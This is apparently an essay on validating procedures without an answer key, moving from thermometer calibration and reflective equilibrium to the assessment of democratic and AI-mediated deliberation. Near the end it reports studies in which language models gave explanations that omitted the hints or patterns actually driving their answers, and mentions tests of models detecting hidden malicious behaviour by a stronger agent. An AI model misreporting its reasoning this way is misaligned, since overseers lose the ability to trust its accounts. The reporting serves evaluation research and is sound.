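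To add a scale to a thermoscope, instrument makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries they tried melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. A thermoscope was enough to rule out some of these. If its fluid stood at different levels in two batches of melting butter, for example, melting butter was probably not a fixed point.

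Boiling water seemed a better choice, but it also varied. According to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026), even the best eighteenth-century thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference, and a committee set up by the Royal Society of London in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. But the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc had found that water gets more than a degree hotter between the first bubbles and a full boil. He thought that air escaping from the water caused some of the bubbles, so he tried to remove it by shaking a flask of water for four weeks. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively.

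Purifying the water had made its boiling point less stable. In 1812 the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that the boiling point also depended on the container. Water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one, and throwing iron filings into the glass vessel lowered the boiling point to 100.0°C.

Henry Cavendish, an English scientist, had recommended avoiding these problems by putting the thermometer in the steam above the water. De Luc doubted this would work, because steam forms inside the water and should take on its temperature. But in 1842 François Marcet heated water to over 105°C before it boiled and found that the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Scientists adopted the steam point without agreeing on why it was so steady. In the 1880s John Aitken found part of the explanation. Steam normally condenses on dust, and without dust it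 can cool below 100°C without condensing. The steam point had seemed fixed partly because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had filtered it.

### Regnault's test

Two thermometers can agree at both fixed points but disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, one filled with alcohol reads 44°C and one filled with water reads 26°C. To find out which is right, we need to know how each liquid's volume depends on temperature, but measuring that requires a thermometer.

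De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On the scale he used, water boiled at 80 degrees, so he calculated that the mixture should be at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, and De Luc concluded that mercury was best. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The English chemist John Dalton denied this, and neither man could settle the matter without a thermometer he already trusted.

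In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and compared them with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air. The NYU slides reproduce his results, some of which appear below in degrees Celsius.

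| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In the last row the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5°C, so their average error must be at least 3.25°C, whatever the true temperature was. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities. They never differed by more than about 0.3°C, even near 340°C.

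This did not prove that air thermometers were correct. They might all have shared an error, and the NYU slides point out that Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3°C at around 320°C. If thermometers filled with the same gas had always agreed perfectly with each other but not with those filled with other gases, scientists could not have used the test to choose between the gases. But mercury thermometers failed a test they could have passed, which gave scientists a reason to prefer air at high temperatures.

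Although he had just discredited mercury thermometers, Regnault even used one inside his air thermometer, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. He could do this because he had learned where a mercury thermometer's faults mattered. The tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, so an error there would hardly have affected the result.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists provisionally accept existing knowledge, use it to investigate further, and then correct it based on what they find. He compares this to wearing scratched glasses, which may still let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

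### Three ways out of the circle

The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Julian Reiss distinguish three responses to the thermometer circle. Reiss discusses them in the chapter "Measurement Between the Absolute and the Arbitrary". Williams sets them out as follows.

The arbitrary option is to define temperature as whatever a chosen thermometer reads. Elgin and Reiss reject it because research, not a definition, should determine whether a thermometer is accurate. If scientists had defined temperature by mercury in glass, they would have had difficulty describing Regnault's finding that two mercury thermometers gave different temperatures for the same thing.

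The absolute option is to assume that we know some temperatures in advance, such as the boiling point of water, and to trust any thermometer that gets them right. But scientists had to use thermometers to discover under what conditions water boils at 100°C. Williams attributes the variation in boiling point to impurities in the water. De Luc's experiments suggest the opposite, since his water overheated after he had removed the air, but they also support the conclusion that we can't assume fixed points in advance. The alcohol and water thermometers show that an instrument can be right at two fixed points and far off between them.

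Elgin and Reiss prefer the equilibrium option, which is to treat beliefs about the instrument and beliefs about the temperature as equally open to revision, and to adjust both until they fit together. Reiss thinks that once they fit well enough for our purposes, asking whether the thermometer gives the *true* temperature has no practical point.

This describes the history better than the other two options do, but a procedure and its results can fit together without being correct. The NYU slides quote Chang as saying that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", because we have no direct way to tell how close we are to it. He measures progress by qualities such as consistency, scope and simplicity, but a group of thermometers could have all of these qualities even if every thermometer were wrong.

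For temperature, this is hard to believe, mainly because very different instruments agree. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with alcohol thermometers and with a thermocouple, which produces an electrical effect when its two ends are at different temperatures. He linked both to an air thermometer, and the results were close to −40°C. He had calibrated some of these instruments with the help of others, so they were not fully independent, but they could still have disagreed considerably. It would be a strange coincidence if the alcohol thermometers and the thermocouple were wrong by the same amount.

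### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls recommended a similar method for adjusting a procedure that selects principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents, sex or religion. This imaginary choice is the procedure, and we can describe it differently, for example by letting people know more or less about their society. Rawls compares the principles they would choose with our considered judgements, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. These are judgements we make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, we can change the description of the procedure or give up the judgement. When the description, the principles and our judgements all fit together, Rawls calls this reflective equilibrium.

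Cummins questioned the authority of this practice. It remains very popular, and Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as the default view of how philosophers should revise their theories.

The standard objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and all be wrong. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that if our considered judgements have no credibility to begin with, making them consistent merely rearranges our prejudices. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath later imagined someone sincerely convinced that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. If he adjusted his principles until they fitted this conviction, he would be in reflective equilibrium.

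Iteration can also lead to different results from different starting points. A well-known way to find a number whose square is 2 is to guess *x* and repeatedly replace it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting at 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Starting at −1 gives the same numbers with a minus sign. The two sequences settle on different answers, which is harmless here because both answers have a square of 2. But if two people start with opposite views about abortion and each reaches a stable equilibrium that still contradicts the other's, they can't both be right.

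Norman Daniels gave the most influential reply, also in 1979. He distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which includes only moral judgements and principles, from wide reflective equilibrium, which also includes background theories about things like human nature and the role of morality in society. These theories should have support that doesn't come from the judgements they help test. A defender of slavery might have principles that fit all his judgements about particular cases. But if he relies on the claim that enslaved people are incapable of governing themselves, he will have trouble reconciling that claim with what historians and psychologists know.

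Like the thermocouple for Pouillet, Daniels's proposal adds a source of evidence that might have given a conflicting result. It works only if the person's mistake depends on a belief that the outside theories can contradict. Another defender of slavery might know all the relevant facts and not care about the suffering of people outside his own group, and no discovery in history or psychology would contradict him.

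Daniels also replied to the complaint about credibility. We trust reports of what people see partly because we can explain how eyesight works, and we have no such explanation for moral judgement. Daniels thought it was too early to demand one, since scientists also relied on observation long before they could explain how it worked. That seems fair, but scientists could meanwhile check whether their predictions came true. T. M. Scanlon has argued that there is no real alternative to reflective equilibrium, because anyone who rejects some of our judgements has to rely on others. His argument may be the best reason to use the method, but it is not evidence that the method usually leads to correct judgements.

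A further weakness is that the person doing the adjusting controls both sides. Regnault could not make his mercury thermometers agree by thinking harder about them. But someone who keeps changing the description of a procedure will probably find a version that gives the answers she wanted. Suppose she tries 100 versions against five yes-or-no judgements, and that all the versions are worthless and produce answers at random. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five, so the chance that at least one does is

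1 − (31/32)^100,

or about 96%. She could guard against this by setting aside another five judgements until she has settled on a version. A worthless version would match all of those only about 3% of the time. Passing this test would show that the procedure agrees with her judgements in new cases, though not that the judgements are correct.

### Experts and elections

Williams considers a version of the equilibrium option for democracy that he calls the expert evaluation solution. Experts study the quality of an election, including whether voters were well informed and sincere. They also study the results of the government's decisions. Epistemic democrats then adjust their views about the election and their views about the decisions until the two sets of views fit together.

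He gives the example of a country that has held an election and gone to war. At first the election seems reliable and the war seems justified. Later research shows that the case for the war left out important facts, and that fear dominated the public discussion. Epistemic democrats now believe that a reliable election led to an unjust war. Both beliefs could be true, because reliable procedures sometimes make mistakes, but epistemic democrats have reason to reconsider both. They may find that the election was less reliable than they thought, or that the war was more defensible.

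Williams finds correcting the election and its results against each other more attractive than trying to certify either one first. The method also helps researchers decide what to investigate. If the war was unjust, for example, they can look for the point at which a better election would have exposed the misleading case for it. But Williams has two doubts about whether the method can work in politics as it did in chemistry.

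Williams's first doubt concerns public justification. A chemist can use a good thermometer even if most people have never heard of it, but a democracy depends on citizens who take the trouble to vote and deliberate well. Williams thinks many sincere people won't bother if they believe the system works badly. So the experts have to convince the public, which has reasons to be suspicious. Even the best experts may be unable to judge something as complicated as a democracy's reliability, and their careers may depend on confirming what their institutions already believe.

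The second doubt is that evaluating a democracy can change it. Williams borrows the idea of interactive knowledge from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who pointed out that people, unlike thermometers, may respond to what researchers say about them. Suppose an electorate gets 80% of questions right when citizens take care and 55% when they don't. If experts announce one of these figures and people believe it, citizens may make it true by taking care after hearing 80% or giving up after hearing 55%. The later evidence would then fit whichever figure the experts had announced.

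This difficulty is real, but researchers could partly study it by publishing evaluations in some towns and not others, then measuring whether people in the towns with published evaluations become better informed or more likely to attend meetings. They might also find the opposite of what Williams expects, since praise can make people complacent. His doubts have less force when an organisation chooses a procedure for its own use. A court system comparing two ways of instructing jurors could apply what it learned without first persuading the electorate.

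A more basic problem is that the experts' two kinds of research may not be independent. If the same experts judge both the election and the war and share a political outlook, their two evaluations may be consistent for that reason alone. Regnault and Pouillet, by contrast, learned something from agreement because their instruments could easily have disagreed.

### Disagreeing with the results

When someone's beliefs about a procedure conflict with their beliefs about its results, they have to decide which to change. A citizen who thinks an assembly keeps making unjust decisions can lose confidence in the assembly or in her own judgment. Probability theory can help her work out how much to lower her confidence in each.

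Suppose she gives a probability of 70% to the assembly being 90% reliable on yes-or-no questions, and 30% to its being only 50% reliable. She takes her own judgement to be 80% reliable, and assumes that her errors are independent of the assembly's. The assembly contradicts her whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If it is 90% reliable, this happens with probability

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

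If it is 50% reliable, it contradicts her half the time.

Now suppose that it contradicts her in 5 of 10 cases. The probability of any particular sequence of five agreements and five contradictions is 0.26⁵ × 0.74⁵, or 0.000264, if the assembly is 90% reliable, and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.000977, if it is 50% reliable. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her confidence that the assembly is 90% reliable should be

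(0.7 × 0.000264) / (0.7 × 0.000264 + 0.3 × 0.000977) ≈ 0.39.

So her confidence falls from 70% to about 39%. But disagreement does not always count against a procedure. If the assembly had contradicted her in only 3 of the 10 cases, her confidence would have risen to 84%, because she should expect even a very good assembly to contradict her about a quarter of the time.

The result also depends heavily on how far she can trust herself.

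| Her own reliability | Her confidence in the assembly after 5 contradictions in 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 14% |

If her judgement is no better than chance, her confidence in the assembly doesn't change, because she would expect to disagree with any assembly half the time. She has no answer key for her own judgements either, so she should be uncertain about her own reliability as well as the assembly's. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is 80% reliable and that she is 50% reliable. After the same ten cases, her confidence in the assembly should fall from 70% to 60%, and her confidence that she is 80% reliable should fall from 50% to 33%. The disagreement gives her some reason to doubt both herself and the assembly, and how much she should doubt each depends on the confidence she started with.

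Suppose her neighbour gives the opposite answer to every question, so the assembly contradicts him in the other five cases. If he also thinks he is 80% reliable, his confidence in the assembly will fall to 39% as well. But exactly one of them is right about each question, so if one is right 80% of the time, the other is right only 20% of the time. At least one of them has calculated correctly from a false estimate of their own reliability.

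This kind of disagreement is a particular problem for epistemic democrats, who aim to avoid controversial assumptions about results. In *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, Ingham (2013) compares this aim to justifying a study's design without assuming the hypothesis it will test. He asks whether the aim is compatible with the common belief that people will always disagree about laws and that this disagreement limits how we may justify democratic procedures.

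An argument for a procedure's reliability can avoid controversial claims about results in its premises, but its conclusion still has implications about results. If the assembly is reliable, most of its decisions are right. A citizen who reasonably believes that half of them are wrong therefore has a reason to reject the conclusion, even if the premises looked uncontroversial. Similarly, a scientist would suspect her equipment if a well-designed study gave results she had strong reason to disbelieve.

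Suppose instead that no reasonable person could deny that the assembly is 90% reliable. When it contradicts our citizen, who is 80% reliable, the probability that the assembly is right is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. She should usually change her mind, and if everyone did the same, much of the disagreement would disappear. So it is hard to maintain all at once that a procedure is highly reliable, that every reasonable person must accept this, and that reasonable people will keep disagreeing with its decisions.

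Estlund discusses a closely related problem in *Democratic Authority*. An opponent of Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes might appeal to Estlund's own view that nobody has to surrender their moral judgement to others. The opponent would argue that if educated people were wiser, giving them more votes would have good long-run effects. But we may reasonably refuse to take their word that the effects are good, so we may reasonably deny that they are wiser. Estlund wants to defeat Mill's plan, but he rejects this argument because the same reasoning would let us deny that universal education, or any other arrangement, leads to better decisions.

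His answer is that "the long run never comes." An arrangement can tend to produce better decisions without having done so by any particular date. A citizen can therefore always accept that it has this tendency and still believe that its effects have been bad so far, so she never has to choose between deferring to it and denying that it is better.

This is logically true, but evidence can accumulate long before it becomes conclusive. If the assembly in the example keeps contradicting the citizen half the time, her confidence that it is 90% reliable should fall to about 15% after 20 cases and about 1% after 40. She could still say the assembly has been unlucky, but she would have little reason to believe it. Estlund partly recognises this. He asks whether it would be unreasonable to refuse to defer to an arrangement that is supposed to be very much better after a very long time. He says his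 intuitions rebel at the idea, and he finds it deeply puzzling why they should.

The defence works much better for the modest claim he makes for democracy. Suppose the citizen thinks there is a 70% chance that the assembly is right 52% of the time and a 30% chance that it is right 50% of the time. If it contradicts her in 50 of 100 cases, her confidence in the 52% figure should fall only from 70% to 69%. She can also disagree with a decision and keep both her own view and her belief that the assembly does better than chance. An assembly that is right 52% of the time would be right in only about 21% of the cases where it contradicts someone who is right 80% of the time.

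## Assessing deliberation about values, among people and with AI

When an assembly discusses assisted suicide or inheritance tax, researchers cannot count how many answers it gets right. They instead measure things such as how fully people justify their demands, whether their survey answers are consistent, how their opinions change, and whether they like the result. Some researchers call their measures reliable, meaning that two people who use the same measure get similar scores, not that the group tends to reach correct decisions.

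### What coders score in a debate

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for scoring speeches. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences after free and reasoned discussion. Coders use seven categories to score each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen.

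| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Someone interrupts the speaker, who objects | The speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | The speaker gives no reason | The speaker gives at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | The speaker appeals to a group's interests | The speaker appeals to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
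| Respect for other people's demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | The speaker ignores them | The speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | The speaker sticks to a position | The speaker proposes a compromise on the matter under debate |

Two of the researchers tested the index on a debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. They coded 56 speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. This figure is slightly inflated because three of the nine judgements for each speech never varied: every speaker could take part normally, every speech referred to some group's interests, and nobody offered a compromise. The coders agreed on 87% of the remaining judgements, and on 73% of those about the level of justification.

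Coders can largely agree about how people argued, but their scores measure the structure of a debate, not the soundness of the arguments. A speaker who gave two complete justifications for keeping slavery would get the top code for justification. Steenbergen and colleagues also left out sincerity, which Habermas's theory requires, because coders can't observe it. A politician who politely presented one of Williams's Trojan horses could score as well as an honest one. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, acknowledge that agreement between coders does not by itself make the index a valid measure of deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell also report that research on deliberation has not produced thresholds for high and low quality.

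The index can partly show whether a real debate meets the conditions of Estlund's model deliberation, since coders can check whether speakers took objections seriously. It gives no information about whether the people affected were present, whether anyone kept quiet for fear of retaliation, or whether the participants recognised good reasons.

### Whether preferences fit with considerations

The Deliberative Reason Index in *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) is meant to measure what good reasoning should produce rather than how it sounds. It compares two kinds of survey answer. Participants rate their agreement with 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and then rank a few policies. Any two participants should agree on the policy rankings about as much as they agree on the considerations.

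For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their answers on the considerations and another between their policy rankings. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the index as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs).

Suppose Dora and Emil have a correlation of 0.7 on considerations and 0.6 on policies, a gap of 0.1. Dora and Farah disagree about both, with correlations of −0.2 and −0.3, so their gap is also 0.1. Emil and Farah have a correlation of 0.1 on considerations but −0.6 on policies, a gap of 0.7. The average gap is 0.3, and the group's score is 0.4. Dora and Farah count as consistent although they disagree, so a group does not need consensus to score well.

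One of the forums was an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest. Before the jury met, its 12 members agreed more about the considerations than about what to do with the road. The group scored −0.07 then and 0.49 afterwards. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low starting score to misleading slogans from developers and environmentalists, which had led people with similar concerns to support opposing policies.

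Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and the average effect of taking part was about 0.11. Scores improved more in forums that began with exercises in working together, especially those where participants wrote their own rules for the discussion. Longer forums did not do better. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved while a control group that only filled in the surveys did not, which suggests that the discussion made the difference. However, the analysis covers 387 of the 722 participants, and all the forums were in Western countries.

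The index measures consistency between people, and Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately avoid judging which policy is right. The calculation only compares participants with one another, so it doesn't test whether a consideration supports a policy. A jury whose members all believed that the road was destroying the reef, and all ranked paving it first, would score a perfect 1. If every participant reversed their policy ranking, the correlation between any two rankings would stay the same, and so would the group's score. This resembles the mirror solution that Poisson found for juries, where swapping right and wrong answers left the records unchanged.

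A score can also rise because people leave. In one forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present and walked out when they realised they would not win. The group's score improved after they left. Perhaps those who stayed did reason better together, but the forum had lost a point of view that Estlund's conditions would require it to hear.

### Opinions before and after

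Political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again. The random sample is a structural feature that makes it more likely that the people affected are present. Quizzes often show that participants have learned something, but they measure correctness only about facts.

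The change in opinion is harder to interpret. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein describe discussions in Colorado among people who mostly agreed with one another. Residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

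If there is a correct position on a scale from liberal to conservative, at least one city must have moved away from it. If the correct position lay between the two cities' starting points, both moved away. If it was more liberal than Boulder's starting point, Colorado Springs moved away, and if it was more conservative than Colorado Springs's, Boulder moved away. So a change of opinion after discussion is not by itself evidence of improvement. Deliberative polls, unlike these discussions, mix people with opposing views and supply expert information. That may prevent the problem, but an observer can't confirm it from the size of the change.

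In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI systems influence people. They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting and chatbots. They then asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six AI systems about these proposals or, in a quarter of cases, about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations about them, but not after conversations about travel.

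Hewitt and colleagues think this agreement between the two procedures gives some reason to regard the AI systems' influence as legitimate, because people can accept the polling process without first agreeing on which way opinions should move. But the procedures might agree because both expose people to the same familiar arguments, including bad ones. They also differed in a way the overall result doesn't show. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls, but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the AI conversations.

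Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts had to decide what went into the briefing materials, and that an AI system might sometimes influence people for the better by moving them in the opposite direction from a poll. Someone would have to judge the arguments on their merits to recognise such a case.

### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). British participants in small groups each wrote a private opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to choose the most promising drafts. Participants then criticised the winning statement,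 and the system revised it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, who was another participant rather than a professional, they preferred the system's about 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members tended to agree more after the process than before. The researchers got similar results in an online assembly of about 200 people who resembled the British population.

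The preferences and ratings measure approval, and the convergence of opinions measures agreement. Flechtner argues that such results leave it unclear whether participants worked through their differences or the system found wording that nobody minded. The Habermas Machine selects statements for their predicted popularity, so popularity is poor evidence that the statements have any other merit. The comparison with human mediators was still fair, because they were also trying to write statements people would like.

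A group can also approve of a statement because its members share a mistake. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, in a sample description of the Habermas Machine, that the system does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If five people all overestimate the cost of benefit fraud, they may all approve of a statement that repeats the error. Approval would be better evidence if participants first learned the relevant facts, particularly for someone who thinks the right policy is whatever informed people would accept.

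Other critics question the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for it may work against what he valued. One response is to change what counts as success. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) says that common ground can include a clear statement of what a group agrees and disagrees about, which the group can then take into a vote or a negotiation. This aim is more modest and easier to test, because each participant can confirm whether the statement describes her own view.

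The approach in *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the discussion to AI representatives, because people who use a mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. To assess this approach, a researcher needs to know whether a representative would answer as its owner would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues studied a related question in 2024. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence that the agents answer surveys much as those people do, but it doesn't show whether an agent would change its position in a discussion when its owner would.

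### An AI-mediated assembly, claim by claim

Suppose a government asks an assembly of 100 randomly chosen citizens whether hospitals should give registered organ donors priority for transplants. An AI system summarises the experts' testimony, collects the members' opinions and drafts a recommendation. The organisers might make seven claims about the assembly, and they can test most of them without knowing which policy is right.

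| Claim | Kind of evidence | Test without an answer key | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The members represent the public | Structure | Compare the opinions and backgrounds of those who stay to the end with a survey of the population | Opponents of priority leave much more often than supporters |
| The AI system reports members' views fairly | Structure | Ask each member to check the summary of her own view | Minority objections go missing more often than majority ones |
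| The members learn the relevant facts | Correctness, about facts only | Quiz them, and a control group, on undisputed facts about transplants | Members do no better than the control group |
| Members' preferences fit their view of the issue | Consistency | Calculate the Deliberative Reason Index before and after, with a control group | The score does not rise, or rises only because dissenters left |
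| The recommendation does not depend on the choice of AI system | Agreement | Run parallel assemblies with different systems and different orders of testimony | The recommendation changes with the system |
| The members accept the recommendation | Approval | Ask them again three months later, without the AI system | Most of them no longer support it |
| The recommendation is just | Correctness, about values | No complete test; look for false premises, contradictions and consequences that nearly everyone rejects | The case for the recommendation depends on one of these faults |

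Suppose the organisers run ten parallel assemblies, and seven recommend priority for donors while three reject it. If the question has one correct answer, at least three assemblies got it wrong, and possibly seven. Even if all ten agreed, they might have relied on the same misleading AI summary, so it helps to vary both the members and the AI system across assemblies.

Only the last claim concerns whether the decision is just, and the organisers can refute a particular argument for that claim more easily than they can confirm the claim itself. If the assembly recommended priority because it would persuade more people to register, and registrations did not increase, that argument would fail. Another argument might still succeed, such as that people willing to give organs deserve to receive them first. The assembly could pass the first six tests and still be wrong about who deserves organs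 first.

### When the participants are AI systems

A developer could go further and let AI systems do the deliberating. Flechtner studied this with groups of five AI agents that discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The study tested 11 configurations of leading models with three sets of instructions, repeating each combination five times, for 1,980 runs in all. In a third of the runs, the agents only answered the surveys, as a baseline. An automated scoring system based on the Discourse Quality Index rated the discussions in the other runs.

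| Measure | People | AI groups told in detail how to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 (all AI discussions) |
| Gain in Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average difference between participants' survey answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that difference after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The AI groups discussed the questions about as well as people did, but their gain in consistency was much smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.076. The gain was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while consistency fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner reports, based on the transcripts, that the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated a view they already shared.

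The small gain is not conclusive evidence of poor reasoning, because a group whose members start with nearly identical answers may already have a high score and little room to improve. But the finding about tone matters for using the Discourse Quality Index on AI systems. When a politician acknowledges an opponent's argument, she may be giving up an advantage, so her respect is some sign that she is listening. A language model that has learned to be polite will show the same respect whether or not the argument affects its conclusion.

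Giving the agents different personalities did not solve the problem. In a pilot with 60 runs, Flechtner wrote profiles based on groups of real assembly members and assigned one to each agent. The agents started further apart than people do, with a difference of 27.7, but their score on the Deliberative Reason Index did not improve. Their views of the considerations moved closer together, while their policy preferences stayed as far apart as before. In human assemblies, discussion brings people's policy preferences closer together more than their views of the considerations.

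AI deliberation has done better on questions with correct answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on estimating a physical quantity, matching a human expert's evaluation, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent, and forecasting events. When the models came from different families, letting them talk to one another improved their judgement more than combining their separate answers did. Most of these results measure correctness, so we can't yet learn much from them about values, where mixing families seems to add less variety than one might hope. In Flechtner's study, mixed groups started with a difference of about 9.5, roughly half that of human groups.

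The problem is most serious when the participants are copies of one model. Suppose *n* participants each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two participants' errors is *r*. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. For 1,000 people whose errors are unrelated, this is 1,000. For 1,000 AI agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2. Evidence that large and varied human groups make good decisions therefore doesn't transfer to an assembly of copies, however many agents take part. Research on correlated model errors suggests that using models from different companies helps only partly.

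### Judging an AI system's moral reasoning

Many people already ask a single AI system for moral advice. One way to assess such a system is to compare its verdicts with public opinion. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected a large set of everyday moral scenarios, paid annotators to label them, and left out those on which the annotators disagreed. A model that does well on the remaining scenarios agrees with most people about easy cases. This is a useful check, much like Estlund's list of disasters, but it gives little information about hard cases.

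A model could also give the right verdict for a bad reason, or because it had read a similar case. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and argue that evaluators should test whether a model responds to the considerations that matter morally. Suppose a model says a doctor should not lie to a patient. An evaluator could change the case so that the patient has asked not to know, or so that the lie would protect someone else from violence, and see whether the model's answer and reasons change in sensible ways.

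*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores the reasoning more directly. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think a good answer should include or avoid. The lists contain more than 23,000 points in total, such as recognising a conflict between two duties. Models' scores on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict their scores on MoReBench, which is more evidence against assuming that skill on questions with checkable answers carries over to moral ones. A model that scores well covers what the experts consider important, but it may weigh those considerations incorrectly, and the experts may have overlooked something.

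Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". But even the ratings of correctness measure people's approval of the advice, and a system trained to please users has an advantage in such a comparison.

Consistency tests have produced less favourable results. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the language models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. As a result, a model might advise against an action when asked whether to do it, but in favour of it when asked whether to refrain. If the dilemma has a correct answer, this is evidence of error whichever moral theory is right.

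Checking a model's reasoning is useful only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that reason step by step before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

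An evaluator can test whether the reasons given for a moral judgment are incomplete by changing a detail that shouldn't matter if those reasons are the full explanation. If a model gives a kidney to one patient rather than another and mentions only medical need, the evaluator can swap the patients' nationalities and ask again. If the model now chooses the other patient and still mentions only medical need, its stated reasons were incomplete at best. The test can detect only influences that the evaluator thinks to vary.

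An assembly's recorded reasons are not a perfect guide to what moved its members either. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of the moral opinions that 160 people had just expressed. Most failed to notice at least one reversal, and many went on to argue for the opposite of their original view. But hidden influences often differ from person to person and may partly cancel out, while a hidden influence on one widely used model would affect everyone who consulted it.

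### Trusting an idealised process

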